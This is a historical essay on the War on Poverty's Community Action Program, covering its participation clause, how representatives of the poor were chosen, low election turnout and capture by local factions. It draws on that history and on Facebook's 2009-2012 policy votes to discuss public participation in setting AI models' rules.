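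Hayes, one of the drafters, later said he had regarded the clause as a general statement of intent that a CAA could satisfy in many ways. The intent was that the program should work with the poor rather than on them. He compared the problem to bad customer relations, and told of a Black seamstress in Chicago who headed a citizens' group and simply wanted the school superintendent to sit down and talk with her. He and his colleagues thought seats for the poor on a board would be more symbolic than substantive.

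Hackett wanted more than that for residents, but not through board seats. He said of the later practice of giving the poor a third of a board, "That's not what we meant at all," because poor members would be outnumbered. He would have paid each neighborhood to write its own plan, which a citywide group and the mayor would then weigh against the others. Both men insisted that they had never meant to bypass the mayors. They were speaking after more than a decade of attacks on the program for doing so, which gave each a reason to remember his intentions as modest. But a shared wish to defend themselves would not explain why they disagreed about what participation required.

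### Coordination, collaboration and mobilization

In *Reassessing the History of the Community Action Program, 1963–1967*, LaRochelle (2018) used archival records to show that the program's designers had outlined three models of community action and that communities drew on all three.

Coordination meant that a CAA would fit separate services into one plan. OEO explained the need for this with simple examples. An adult who could not read had to learn before job training would help, and a mother on welfare could not attend training unless somebody looked after her children. The schools, clinics and welfare offices kept their own authority. Residents could point out where services failed, but they did not need power over anyone. Hackett thought the Budget Bureau's staff cared more about this kind of efficiency than about making the poor a political force.

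The Arkansas River Valley agency (ARVAC), which served a group of rural counties, is an example of coordination. In such a place, a school, a clinic and an employment office may be in different towns, so an agency can do a lot of good by getting them to work together and has little reason to fight any of them.

Under the collaboration model, a CAA was supposed to plan with city hall. Hackett preferred a version of this in which residents would draft proposals and the mayor would have to approve the final plan. He also admired the nonprofit that Los Angeles had set up for a program in Watts to meet his committee's criteria. It had representatives of the state, the county, the city and two school systems. Collaboration gave residents real influence over what went into a plan, but it depended on a mayor who thought their involvement was in his own interest. Hackett admitted that Mayor Richard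 Daley of Chicago did not welcome neighborhoods with a power base of their own.

Mobilization could set a CAA against those same partners. The agency would help the poor organize, choose their own demands and press those demands on landlords, schools and city hall. According to *Pat and Dick*, a 1969 Harvard Crimson review of a book on the program, the reasoning was that poor people lacked influence over the decisions that most concerned them, so they needed organizations to represent them in the ordinary contest between interests. Such an agency might count a successful rent strike as an achievement even though an official on its board might see it as a betrayal.

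LaRochelle also coded 98 CAAs by model. Only 12 were mobilizing agencies, which chiefly organized the poor against local institutions.

| Group in LaRochelle's sample | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization | about 12 | just over 12% |
| Coordination or collaboration | about 86 | just under 88% |

That is a useful correction to the program's reputation, which owes much to places such as Newark, where the CAA and city hall became open enemies. But the figure is imprecise. The sample covers 6 to 10 percent of all CAAs, depending on which total is used, and even if the 98 were a random draw, the true share of mobilizing agencies could be anywhere from about 6 to 19 percent. A historian can code only agencies that left records, and a single label may miss changes over the years. The count also gives a small rural council the same weight as a big-city agency. Large cities received most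 of the money, so if mobilizing agencies were concentrated there, they reached a larger share of the poor than 12 percent would suggest.

The designers themselves are even harder to sort. LaRochelle places Hayes among the supporters of mobilization, but Hayes said that the group was "not talking about any radical shift of authority to the poor". He considered Mobilization for Youth too ambitious and too academic, and had not thought of it as a model. If community action had a model at all, he thought it was Gray Areas.

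### Did the government know what it was doing?

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a social scientist who had helped plan the War on Poverty as a Labor Department official, thought the confusion was the central fact about the program. He argued this in lectures in 1967 and in *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969). *Reason* magazine quotes his verdict: "The government did not know what it was doing. It had a theory."

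Moynihan argued that the government had put into law an idea whose consequences it had not worked out. Sociologists had theories about why people were poor and how organizing them might help, but nobody had shown that the theories worked, and none of the White House lawyers who made the key decisions knew the social science especially well. In his account, some social scientists then moved from bringing the poor into the system to using them against it, and groups of the poor in one city after another tried to push aside mayors and established agencies. He thought this frightened working-class and lower-middle-class voters and used up a short period in which Congress might have accepted lasting reforms, such as guaranteed employment or a minimum income. He also complained, according to Time's *An Indictment of the War on Poverty*, that no Black person had any role of consequence in drafting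 a program so focused on Black neighborhoods.

Moynihan was not neutral. The New Republic's *Review of From Poverty to Dignity by Charles Hampden-Turner* points out that he and Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz had stressed unemployment as the cause of welfare dependency, and that community action was the alternative to their approach. He had at least partly backed the losing side, and his book argued that the winners had wasted the opportunity. His evidence is worth checking for that reason, though his bias doesn't make him wrong.

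LaRochelle argues that what Moynihan took for confusion was deliberate. On this reading, CAP was a bold experiment in how to run public programs. Its designers set out several models because they wanted communities to choose among them, and the spread of agencies across the models shows that communities did. Hayes confirmed part of this, saying that local choice of programs was in the proposal from the beginning and never became an issue. He also rejected Moynihan's account of where the trouble came from. He said that Ohlin's theory had practically no influence on how OEO ran the program, and that the staff who launched it were largely those who had planned it, so radicals had not taken over in between. He blamed the turbulence of the late 1960s far more than the wording of the Act. Yarmolinsky blamed money, because once the budget stopped growing, OEO had to either cut off agencies that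 had just started or turn away communities that were about to apply.

The drafters were less ignorant than Moynihan implied. Hackett wanted to start slowly, with about ten demonstration projects, because he thought nobody knew much about fighting poverty. Hayes and Boone proposed a large research and demonstration program for the same reason. Theodore Sorensen, a White House adviser, told them to drop the plan and start at full scale. Yarmolinsky defended the decision, arguing that another year of study would have taught them little. The government therefore knew the idea was untested and chose to proceed. This weakens LaRochelle's case as well as Moynihan's, because an experiment needs a way to compare results before everyone adopts the method, and the White House had turned down the versions of the program that would have provided one.

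The drafters' words support Moynihan's account of the clause. They meant to leave communities free to choose their programs, and perhaps to choose among ways of organizing a CAA. The clause also left open who would win if the poor and the mayor disagreed, but the drafters did not intend this, because they had not expected that dispute. Hackett said that since nobody had defined the language, "it became what it became." Hayes said the fight over representation took them by surprise and that they were much too slow to see that OEO needed rules on how many seats the poor should have.

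Chester, Pennsylvania, shows how that happened. Stanley Branch, who led a local civil rights group, demanded that the group receive the city's CAP grant. Hayes felt that the clause made it hard to dismiss anyone with some claim to represent the poor, so he pressed the mayor to negotiate. The city set up the agency, and Hayes believed that Branch became its executive director. Just as Hayes was about to meet the two men to settle the agreement, another member of Branch's group telephoned to say he had formed a rival group. Hayes later suspected that his meetings had given such objectors a legitimacy they had lacked and perhaps did not deserve. Because the clause did not specify who represented the poor or what powers those representatives had, it rewarded whoever was best placed to claim the role and its powers.

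### An undefined grant of power over an AI model

Suppose a developer and several tenants' associations agree on a principle for a housing chatbot: "Tenants will take the fullest practicable part in deciding how the model answers questions about eviction." Everyone signs it willingly. A few months later they have to decide whether the model should explain how a tenant can lawfully withhold rent when a landlord refuses to make repairs. The developer's lawyers want the model only to refer such tenants to a lawyer. The tenants want a direct answer, because many of them cannot find a lawyer in time.

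Each of the three models gives the tenants a different part in that decision:

| Model | What it asked of a CAA | Its counterpart for AI | What happens to the rent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Fit existing services into one plan | Advice on existing rules | Tenants report where referrals fail, and the developer decides |
| Collaboration | Plan together with city hall | Shared drafting | Tenants and developer write the rule together, and neither can change it alone |
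| Mobilization | Organize the poor to press their own demands | An organized public able to contest the developer | Tenants run their own tests, publish bad answers and challenge the rule before an outside panel |

A developer that expected only to receive advice could hold two hearings, keep the referral rule and believe it had honored the principle. Tenants who expected to help draft the rule as equals would say the developer had broken its word. Tenants who expected a way to contest the rule would ask where the panel was and who was paying for their testers. All of them could be acting in good faith, because "fullest practicable part" can be read in all three ways. More careful wording about rent or eviction would not help, because they disagree about who decides.

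Taking advice from tenants requires the least of a developer and can still improve a model, just as a coordinating CAA could help a rural family without taking authority from anyone. But it gives tenants no power to set the model's values. Shared drafting gives them that power only if the agreement specifies what happens when the two sides cannot agree. Hackett's version of collaboration left final approval with the mayor, and if an AI version left it with the developer, tenants would still only be advising. His objection to mixed boards also applies here. Tenants would do better to write a complete draft among themselves, with their own advisers, and then negotiate over it than to take a few seats on a developer's committee.

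An organized public would also need money, technical help, and access to the model for its own tests. It could catch failures that a friendly committee might miss or prefer not to mention. But the problem of Chester could recur, since the developer would have to decide which tenants' association spoke for tenants, and a second association could form soon after.

The same vagueness would probably have a different effect in AI because of who would interpret the words. In the 1960s, residents who thought a city had shut them out could complain to a third party, OEO, which held the grant money. The undefined clause therefore let some groups claim more than Hayes had meant to give them. An AI developer, by contrast, would be both a party to the dispute and, unless a law or contract appointed somebody else, its judge. It would decide what was "practicable" and would know more than the tenants about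 what the model could do. Tenants would more likely end up with less than they expected, and the loss might attract little notice because there would be no board on which to fight about it.

LaRochelle's defense of flexibility applies only partly to AI. Communities that adapt their own copies of an open-weight model could each choose a different division of power, and others could learn from the results. But a rule that applies to every user of a shared model needs one final decision-maker, and a developer that calls the process for setting that rule flexible has only delayed naming one.

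The parties can easily check whether they mean the same thing before they sign. Each could write down who would decide the rent question if they disagreed, and they could then compare answers. Hackett thought somebody should have had this kind of conversation with the mayors, almost one by one, to explain what was at stake in involving poor neighborhoods. No such conversation took place, and the grants went out anyway.

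## How representatives of the poor were chosen

The 1964 Act required the poor to take part but gave no method for choosing who would speak for them, so each city settled on its own. Some city governments appointed the representatives. Elsewhere established organizations nominated them, residents picked them at neighborhood meetings, or the city held an election. The method largely determined whom a representative had to satisfy to keep the seat. Rules varied, but the usual pattern was this:

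| Method | Who could stand | Who chose | Whom the winner answered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anyone acceptable to city hall | The mayor or an official under the mayor | The official who made the appointment |
| Nomination by organizations | Leaders and members of local groups | The groups that the city recognized | The nominating group |
| Neighborhood meeting | Residents, usually those in the room | Residents who came | Whoever came to the next meeting |
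| Direct election | Residents, in some cities only those below an income limit | Adults living in the area | Voters, if the city held another election |

### Chicago, New York and Philadelphia

Peterson (1970), in *Forms of Representation*, compared how three cities chose representatives of the poor and what those representatives then did. Between June 1965 and August 1966 he interviewed more than 175 people, attended poverty meetings and read committee minutes. He took from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin the point that "representation" has several meanings, and he kept four of them apart:

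- Formal representation is the procedure that gives someone a seat.
- Descriptive representation is how closely the representatives resemble their neighbors, for instance in income or race.
- Interest representation concerns whose interests they pursue.
- Actual representation is how much they influence decisions.

In Chicago, the directors of the neighborhood service centers appointed each neighborhood's representatives to the citywide poverty council. It began to seem likely only in the spring of 1966 that neighborhood councils would soon choose at least one representative each. Peterson rated actual representation in Chicago as very low and considered it almost purely symbolic.

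New York relied on organizations to choose representatives of the poor. In four neighborhoods, community leaders formed a new body and the city recognized them as the policymakers for the local program, though no resident had voted for them. Yet in East Harlem, representatives of the poor tried to change the structure and policies of the schools, which mattered to far more people than had chosen the representatives.

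Philadelphia held elections, with four polling places in each area. Any resident aged 21 or over could vote for up to twelve candidates. Council members had to have incomes below a set limit. Officials did not enforce the limit strictly, but the great majority of members met it. In three areas Peterson selected at random, 72 percent of the representatives were Black, 25 percent were white and 3 percent were Spanish-speaking. He also cited an estimate that about 80 percent of those elected across the city were nonwhite.

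Philadelphia did well on the first two of Peterson's measures because its representatives were elected and were themselves poor. But they did not keep much power. In January 1966, *Promoting Participation of the Poor* (Shostak, 1966) described the city's effort as pioneering. Later that year, Shostak wrote that the poor "were rendered as powerless as ever." Peterson, who quotes the remark, considered it an exaggeration because the representatives still had some say over who got jobs, but he agreed that their influence had declined.

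An income limit could also lead a board to do less for its neighborhood, even if it made the board resemble the neighborhood more closely. Oakland, California, required its representatives to earn less than $3,000 a year. Peterson noted that such rules shut out middle-class neighborhood leaders who wanted to pursue aims the whole area shared.

Peterson also argued that the method of selection depended on the political resources of the groups competing for control. Chicago had a powerful mayor, while New York's was losing strength and faced a reform movement. If Peterson was right, copying Philadelphia's ballots would not have been enough to give poor residents of another city much influence, because the mayor could still have weakened whatever body they elected. Three cities are too few to separate the effect of the selection method from that of their other differences. Even so, the comparison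 suggests that voting rules alone are not enough to judge a process by.

### The elections and their turnout

According to Shostak, Philadelphia was the only city that had helped the poor elect their own representatives by the start of 1966. Several others soon tried. In April 1966, Frost's *The Washington Dilemma* reported that the Office of Economic Opportunity had spent $61,000 on an election in Los Angeles in which less than one percent took part. It listed Kansas City, Cleveland and Chester as similar failures. Time's *Poverty* put turnout at 4 percent in Cleveland and 2.7 percent in Philadelphia's first election, slightly above the 2.6 percent in the table.

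| City | Election | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 1965 | 2.6% |
| Philadelphia | 1966 | 5.4% |
| Philadelphia | 1967 | 3.5% |
| Cleveland | By 1966 | 4% |
| Los Angeles | By early 1966 | Under 1% |

These percentages are approximate because nobody had an exact list of eligible voters. For Philadelphia, Peterson had to use a census count of everyone aged 18 or over, which made turnout look slightly lower than it was. Any plausible correction to the 3 percent figure would still leave turnout very low.

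OEO soon lost enthusiasm for elections. In early March 1966 Shriver told a congressional committee that the agency was prepared to consider ending them, "at least at the expense of the federal government." Time reported that he then abandoned the idea of elections. Philadelphia still held another one in 1967, after Washington's support had ended. According to Frost, OEO also stopped insisting that a third of each board be poor, and instead stressed representatives from poor areas, who did not have to be poor themselves. Frost expected the failed elections to strengthen local politicians, who could say that they had offered the poor a vote and the poor had stayed home.

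### Why so few people voted

Turnout may have been low because little was at stake. Representatives of the poor generally held about 30 percent of the seats on a city's board, according to Time. The boards also had limited discretion, since much of the money went to programs that OEO had designed. Philadelphia's turnout fell in 1967, after the representatives had lost influence, which fits this explanation. The doubling of turnout a year earlier fits it less well.

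Poor publicity may also have kept people away. Residents had to find out that a new kind of body existed, that it would hold an election and that they could vote in it. If poor publicity had been the main obstacle in Philadelphia, turnout should have kept rising as the elections became familiar, but it rose once and then fell.

Peterson estimated that turnout in Philadelphia was higher in sections where more of the candidates lived, which suggests that many people voted for a more personal reason, that they knew someone on the ballot. He had to estimate turnout because the city recorded the number of voters in each area, but only the number of votes in the smaller voting sections within it. Each person could cast up to twelve votes, so he assumed that voters throughout an area cast the same average number. For example, if 1,000 voters cast 6,000 votes in an area, and 1,800 of those votes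 came from one section, he would estimate that 300 people had voted there. Part of the correlation may be an artifact of this assumption, since voters with more friends on the ballot may have used more of their twelve votes. Either way, knowing candidates led people to cast more votes, and people with no friend on the ballot had less reason to vote.

Distrust is harder to measure. According to the Office of Economic Opportunity, Herbert Hill, the labor director of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, told its 1965 convention that the program was an extension of "white welfare paternalism." That was one leader's opinion, not a survey of people who stayed home. But there is some evidence that apathy alone does not explain the low turnout. In Cleveland, where only 4 percent voted, slum residents marched on city hall and left dead rats on the steps to demand better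 housing. The few hundred marchers may not represent all the nonvoters, but their protest shows that some poor people would act when they had a specific demand and an official who could receive it.

The evidence suggests that residents didn't vote more because the boards had weak powers and the stakes were small than because they hadn't heard about the elections, though no study of the time asked enough nonvoters to settle the matter. Better advertising would have helped only those who did not know about the elections. Drawing in residents who thought the boards were weak would have required giving the boards more power.

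Defenders of the program replied that participation trained new leaders even if few people voted. Eisinger (1978), in *The Community Action Program and the Development of Black Political Leadership*, tested this by interviewing 210 Black mayors, city council members and state legislators across the country. Forty-two of them, or 20 percent, had worked, volunteered or served on a board in community action before they first won office. The share was 23 percent among those first elected after 1964, and it grew with each later group of newcomers. Just over half of the 42 sat in state legislatures, compared with about a third of the officials with a background in civil rights groups but not community action.

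The program clearly gave future politicians a place to work, but it may not have been why they entered politics. Thirty-eight of the 42 had also been active in civil rights organizations, so many might have run for office anyway. Eisinger also counted employees, volunteers and board members together. His figures are therefore much better evidence for participation in general than for electing representatives of the poor, since a paid organizer or an appointed board member could have learned the same skills.

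### Facebook's policy votes, 2009 to 2012

Facebook later held far larger votes, in which users decided on written rules, as voters on an AI constitution would. In February 2009 a change to its terms let the company keep using people's information after they had left the site, but it withdrew the change after widespread protests. Facebook (2009) then announced that users could comment and vote on its policies, and that the result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users voted. The process did not cover the timing or release of products, although products had to comply with the policies.

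In *A Democracy called Facebook*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos reconstruct how Facebook's voting system worked. The company published a draft and invited comments. If the draft drew 7,000 comments, users had seven days to vote on it; otherwise Facebook put it into effect. Users could accept or reject a whole document but not vote on its parts. The first proposal went straight to a vote, and only two of the next eleven drew enough comments for one.

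| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout | Needed to bind Facebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 200 million | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 60 million | 74% for the new policies |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | Over 270 million | 87% for keeping the old policies |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 668,872 | 0.06% | 318 million | 88% for keeping the old policies |

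Facebook adopted the new policies after all three votes. In 2009 most voters supported them, and the company said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In June 2012 voters rejected the changes, and Facebook applied the threshold. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's announcement that the result was only advisory and that the changes would go ahead. The December proposal would also abolish voting. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012), the company's vice president for communications and public policy, reported that 589,141 people had voted to keep the old policies and that Facebook would adopt the new ones that day.

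Facebook followed its published rules in 2012, but those rules made a binding "no" vote almost impossible. The threshold was a percentage of users, so as the site grew, the number of votes required rose from about 60 million to 318 million, roughly the population of the United States. Ted Ullyot, Facebook's general counsel, had said in 2009 that the company would consider lowering the threshold, but Schrage (2012) confirmed in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the process had not changed since then. Philadelphia had no minimum turnout, and its representatives took their seats after fewer than 3 percent of eligible voters took part.

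Schrage said that the company had made substantial efforts to inform people by email and in their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analyzed 5,269 comments that users posted around the final vote and found that many complained about poor notice. Some people had found the company's message in a spam folder or a secondary inbox after voting closed. The researchers point out that Facebook knew how to raise turnout, because its messages had measurably done so in an experiment with 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections, but it did not use such methods for its own votes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, also objected that the one-week voting period was too short and the 30 percent turnout threshold too high, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

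More publicity would have brought more voters, but hardly the 500 times as many that the December vote needed. The turnout threshold did more damage than the poor notice. Facebook said it ended the votes because the system had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. That was true, and it resulted from the company's rule that 7,000 comments would trigger a vote. Before the June 2012 vote, the privacy activist Max Schrems set up a website that helped users reach that number, and many people later pasted identical text into their comments. They had no reason to write anything more thoughtful, because the rule required only a certain number of comments.

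Another of Schrage's reasons for rethinking the process was that regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the Irish data protection authority now supervised the company. Regulators can enforce rules that a user vote cannot, but they had not asked users whether they wanted the new policies, and the users who voted had rejected them.

A developer that let users vote on its model's constitution could repeat all of this. If it set a turnout threshold that no global vote can meet, its own draft would stay in force, and it could still call the process democratic. Without a threshold, a very small share of users could decide for everyone. The 589,141 people who voted against the December policies were 88 percent of voters but less than 0.06 percent of users, and nobody can infer from their votes what the other billion wanted.

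### Who is affected by a general-purpose model

Facebook at least had a list of eligible voters, its active users, though this left out people who appeared in a friend's photograph but had no account. For a general-purpose AI model, a list of users would leave out a much larger share of the people affected. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to rank 200 applicants for a job, and the developer asks its users whether the model may mark people down for gaps in employment. The recruiter can vote, but an applicant who spent three years caring for a parent can vote only if she also uses the model.

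In *Control-Sharing of Administrative Functions in the City*, a study of American cities, Eisinger (1970) distinguished two bases for giving citizens a share in running public services. Representation by territory gives control to an area's residents, whether or not they use a particular service. Representation by clientele gives seats to the people an agency serves, such as public housing tenants. He observed that drawing a territory's boundary and giving its residents something to decide can make it a community, even if it wasn't one before.

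Defining the electorate by territory has practical advantages for AI. Countries and cities have boundaries and, usually, some record of who lives there. An electorate of residents also includes people who have never used a chatbot, but it leaves out people abroad whom the same model affects.

Representation by clientele better matches the people a model affects, since job applicants could help set the rules on hiring and tenants could help set the rules on eviction. But there is no register of such groups, so rival organizations could each claim to speak for them. The people affected also vary with the question. Nearly everyone has a stake in whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but few people besides a hospital's patients and staff have a stake in how it words that hospital's discharge notes.

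It makes more sense, then, to define the affected public for each rule than for a whole model. Somebody must still decide who belongs to that public before it can vote, because a vote cannot settle who may take part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The developer is a poor choice to decide alone, because it could exclude the people most likely to object. It could instead publish a proposed list of affected groups for each rule, and an outside body could hear from people who say they were left out. The list would still be somewhat arbitrary, but groups the developer had overlooked could complain to that body.

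### Open votes, recruited panels and random selection

An open vote lets everyone eligible take part, and nobody has to trust an organizer's choice of participants. But it gives the most influence to people who are already interested or organized. If 100,000 people may vote and 1 percent do, 501 voters can decide the result. Online, the organizer must also prevent people from voting twice, which is harder if they can vote without an account.

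A recruited panel solves the problem of turnout by paying or inviting a fixed number of people. Anthropic and OpenAI both used panels of about 1,000. The organizer can match a panel to the population by age, gender or income, which makes it more representative in those respects than the few who turn up for an open vote. But people who join survey panels may differ from their neighbors in ways that nobody measured. And like the center directors in Chicago, a developer that hires the recruiter and sets the screening questions has considerable control over who takes part, even if it chooses in good faith.

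With random selection, the organizer invites people drawn at random from a list of names or addresses that covers the whole population, then chooses a balanced group from those who accept. If it sends 10,000 invitations and 4 percent accept, the same rate as the turnout in Cleveland, it can draw 100 members from those 400 people. Random selection does not remove self-selection, because the people who accept will still be unusually willing to give up their time. But it does prevent a faction from increasing its influence by bringing its supporters to the polls, because supporters who are not invited cannot join.

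Random selection can still leave out a small group. If 1 percent of the population is blind, a purely random panel of 100 has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of including no blind people. That would be a serious gap in a panel deciding how a model should describe images. The organizer can reserve places for people whom a rule heavily affects and fill those places by lot too, so that no single association chooses the members.

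The remaining weakness of random selection is that members answer to nobody, whereas elected representatives who want to keep their seats have to consider the voters. A panel that meets for a few weekends also cannot offer training comparable to that of the future politicians in Eisinger's survey, who had spent an average of 3.9 years in community action. Staggered terms of a year or two would give members more training, and publishing the reasons for each decision would let outsiders judge their work.

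Random selection with some reserved places has the best case for a binding decision on a rule that affects nonusers. An open vote would suit a smaller community choosing the values of its own adapted model, where residents know the candidates and can see what the winners do. A recruited panel is adequate for advice. All three methods depend on what participants learn before they decide. Engelmann and colleagues blame many of Facebook's problems on its monopoly on presenting the issues, and recommend that several outside parties prepare competing explanations. A developer that wrote the only briefing would keep much of its influence over the outcome, regardless of who took part.

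## Capture by local factions

When fewer than one resident in twenty votes, a group that can bring a few hundred people to the polls can elect an entire board. Factions seldom had to break a rule to capture a board, because turnout was low, organizers decided who would be on the ballot, and the winners had jobs and contracts to hand out.

Suppose 10,000 adults live in an area and 300 of them vote for twelve seats, with up to twelve votes each, as in Philadelphia. A local organization runs twelve candidates and brings 100 of those voters, who each vote for all twelve, so every candidate on its slate gets 100 votes. The other 200 voters divide their 2,400 votes among forty people they know, an average of 60 each. The organization could win most of the seats, and perhaps all of them, with the support of 1 percent of the adults. Where organizations nominated the representatives directly, as in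 New York, a faction needed only the city's recognition.

Jobs then helped the winners keep control. In fiscal year 1967, CAAs employed 85,000 poor people, or about 80 per agency. These employees and their families had a strong reason to support the people who had hired them, while a resident who wanted better schools had little to gain from turning out. Churches and charities that ran programs under contract had a similar interest in keeping the board as it was.

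### Philadelphia

Mayor James Tate established Philadelphia's Anti-Poverty Action Committee by executive order in February 1965, and Charles Bowser led it, according to the City of Philadelphia's *History*. Residents of poor areas elected local councils, but Tate, Bowser and Samuel Evans, a civic leader allied with the mayor, used the citywide committee's jobs as patronage.

Council members kept a say over jobs, which gave each of them something to show their neighbors and a reason not to quarrel with the officials who controlled the hiring. Tate gained elected councils that had much to lose by opposing him. Residents without a friend on a council lost out. So did anyone who wanted the councils to challenge the city over schools, the way representatives in East Harlem did.

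Philadelphia was a case of co-optation as well as capture, because city hall won over people whom the poor had elected. The effect on services is less clear. Whatever the motive for hiring, the wages went to neighborhoods that needed them, and a clerk who owed the job to a council member could still do it well. Patronage more likely weakened complaints about bad services, because the people best placed to complain had relatives or friends on the payroll.

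In 1967 the city replaced the committee with a commission of 31 to 45 members that included people from the mayor's office, the city council and each of twelve neighborhood councils. If each neighborhood council sent one person, those twelve held between 27 and 39 percent of the seats, too few to win a vote on their own even if they had all resisted the offer of jobs.

### HARYOU-ACT in Harlem

In Harlem, the fight for control took place before the main program began, and residents did not vote on it. The psychologist Kenneth Clark founded Harlem Youth Opportunities Unlimited (HARYOU) in 1962 with ministers, community leaders and government officials. According to NYC Municipal Archives' *Harlem Youth Opportunities Unlimited*, Mayor Robert Wagner and a neighborhood association gave it $230,000 for an eighteen-month study. HARYOU's 1964 report, *Youth in the Ghetto*, found that 80 percent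 of children in the sixth grade and below were behind in reading. The report was also a spending plan, and CUNY Graduate Center's *Dr. Clark, Harlem and the War on Poverty* describes HARYOU as a three-year, $110 million prototype.

Adam Clayton Powell represented Harlem in Congress and chaired the House Committee on Education and Labor. He had set up his own organization, Associated Community Teams (ACT), and put an ally, Livingston Wingate, in charge. In an oral history, Columbia University Libraries' *Kenneth Clark* (2006), Clark said he had tolerated ACT as Powell's "pork barrel" in exchange for being left alone. By Clark's account, Powell telephoned him after reading the finished HARYOU plan and said, "With your brains and my power, we'll split millions." Powell added that he could not let such a program into his community without controlling it.

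Clark refused and asked for HARYOU to remain independent. Powell answered that an independent HARYOU would threaten him. According to the interviews published by Columbia University Libraries, he warned Clark that Wagner would take orders from Washington. He also said that Clark's main ally, the Harlem politician Ray Jones, would have no power in the matter as long as Powell chaired the committee. Clark said he left "totally defeated", and HARYOU and ACT merged into HARYOU-ACT.

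Hackett, the federal official who had admired Harlem's planning, remembered two rival groups that merged and then produced one plan. In Clark's account, HARYOU finished its plan before the merger, which followed his defeat. Hackett saw the merger as a useful compromise, while Clark saw it as a takeover that turned the organization into an "institutionalized hustle".

Clark lost this dispute, and he recorded at least part of his account in 1976, about twelve years later. Time's *No Place Like Home*, a report from the period, supports him on the main point. It said Powell was threatening to hamstring the venture unless he got a veto over the choice of its executive director. Clark is the only source for the offer to split millions.

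Powell used his influence over the program's federal money to gain control of the director's post and, through it, of hiring and contracts. Clark lost the chance to carry out his plan. Harlem's residents had no formal say in either man's role, so better election rules would not have prevented the takeover.

HARYOU-ACT did provide services, which NYC Municipal Archives lists as including job training, homework help, drug treatment, halfway houses for delinquent youths and an arts program. The Archives puts its funding at $3.4 million from the city and $1 million from the federal government. One grant went to a theater school run by the playwright LeRoi Jones. According to a clipping in *Race Riots*, a file of press reports from the period, the school received $40,000 for eight weeks of classes for 400 young people. They were taught remedial reading, mathematics and what Jones called "hard-core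 nationalism", among other subjects. The clipping presented the grant as federal money for "hate dramas", while an OEO official defended the overall summer program as a good one. OEO later turned down a request for more funding for the theater.

The agency's accounts were poorly kept. The city comptroller's report on the two years to June 1966 found a missing bank account, unreconciled petty cash, and no records of purchases of furniture and supplies. After reports of mismanagement, the city withheld more than $1 million during an investigation, nearly a quarter of the funding listed above. Missing records do not prove theft, and an agency that grew this quickly might have kept bad books under Clark too. HARYOU had run only pilot programs before he left, so there is no record of his management to compare with Wingate's. Withholding that much money probably disrupted services for young people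 who had played no part in the dispute.

### San Francisco

San Francisco's neighborhood groups publicly fought the mayor for control of the city's community action program. According to Martin's *Precarious City* (2014), Mayor John Shelley created an Economic Opportunity Council in September 1964 and filled its decision-making body mostly with white politicians, businessmen and labor leaders. His administration chose four target areas, which contained half of the city's unemployed and 85 percent of the families on its main welfare program. Residents of these areas had little part in running the community action program.

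On February 26, 1965, residents and civil rights groups packed a church in the Western Addition, a largely Black neighborhood, to discuss the program. Wilfred Ussery of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) told them the government had meant to put a "lid on the civil rights movement", but that the program still had potential. He and his allies wanted people from the target areas to hold a majority on the governing bodies. They hoped to use the money for jobs and training, and to resist redevelopment projects that were pushing Black residents out of their homes.

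Shelley accused these "so-called new leaders" of wanting control over policy and money. According to a clipping in *Race Riots*, he called a resident majority "totally unacceptable" because it would destroy the only structure the federal government had so far accepted. He saw the demand as an attempt to capture the program, while the people in the church thought he had already captured it by appointing its board.

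The civil rights groups were divided. Lawyers and ministers in the older leadership preferred negotiation, while younger activists had organized sit-ins against employers who would not hire Black workers. This dispute had already split the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The branch president resigned in October 1964 over its support for a redevelopment plan, and in December the members elected most of a dissident slate. The losers accused CORE of trying to take over the branch.

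The factions cooperated against Shelley and, in Martin's account, won the battle for participation, but their differences returned immediately. Activists such as Ussery moved into leading positions in the antipoverty agencies and spent their time trying to change them from within. Meanwhile, the crowds that had pressured the mayor shrank. By the fall of 1966 the militants had lost much of their influence in both the program and the civil rights movement.

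Community organizations had gained seats and the mayor had lost some control, but the residents' movement was weaker than before. Martin attributes the decline largely to the work of running the agencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sit-in campaign was already losing momentum in the fall of 1964, before the antipoverty program started work in the Western Addition. The first services there began in the spring of 1965, without waiting for the factions to settle their differences. The movement's weakness probably did more harm to residents' efforts to stop redevelopment, which depended on large numbers of people, than to services.

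At about this time, the Chicago community organizer Saul Alinsky advised a San Francisco audience to form groups of the people directly affected by segregation and to pay their own bills. A group that followed this advice could criticize an antipoverty board without risking its staff's wages, although very poor members might struggle to pay for an office.

### Capture and ordinary politics

Running a slate, filling a meeting with supporters and hiring people who share one's aims are all normal in politics. The cases differ in what the organizers did with power and whether anyone could take it back. San Francisco's groups did ordinary organizing, even if Shelley disliked it. They campaigned openly for more residents' seats, which rival residents could also have filled. In Philadelphia, patronage gave elected members a private reason to keep quiet, which comes closer to capture. Powell's demand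 for personal control is the clearest example of capture, and if Clark remembered the telephone call correctly, Powell also wanted a share of the money.

In October 1964 Powell sent the writer Robert Penn Warren a revised text about his own career, in which he described himself as a real spokesman for Black Americans "by and with their own choice" (Powell 1964). Harlem's voters had repeatedly elected him to Congress, and nobody had elected Clark. Clark acknowledged that his plan would have changed Harlem's political and social structure, so an elected politician could reasonably object to a professor proposing to do that with public money. But Harlem had elected Powell to make laws, which did not entitle him to choose a local agency's director, let alone take a share of its budget.

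Defenders of patronage can also argue that it gave poor people wages and political experience. A fifth of the Black officials in Eisinger's survey had worked or volunteered in community action before they won office. A job from a council member could start a career for someone with no other route into city government. This is a good argument for hiring local people, but an agency could have hired them through open applications and given the same experience to residents without connections.

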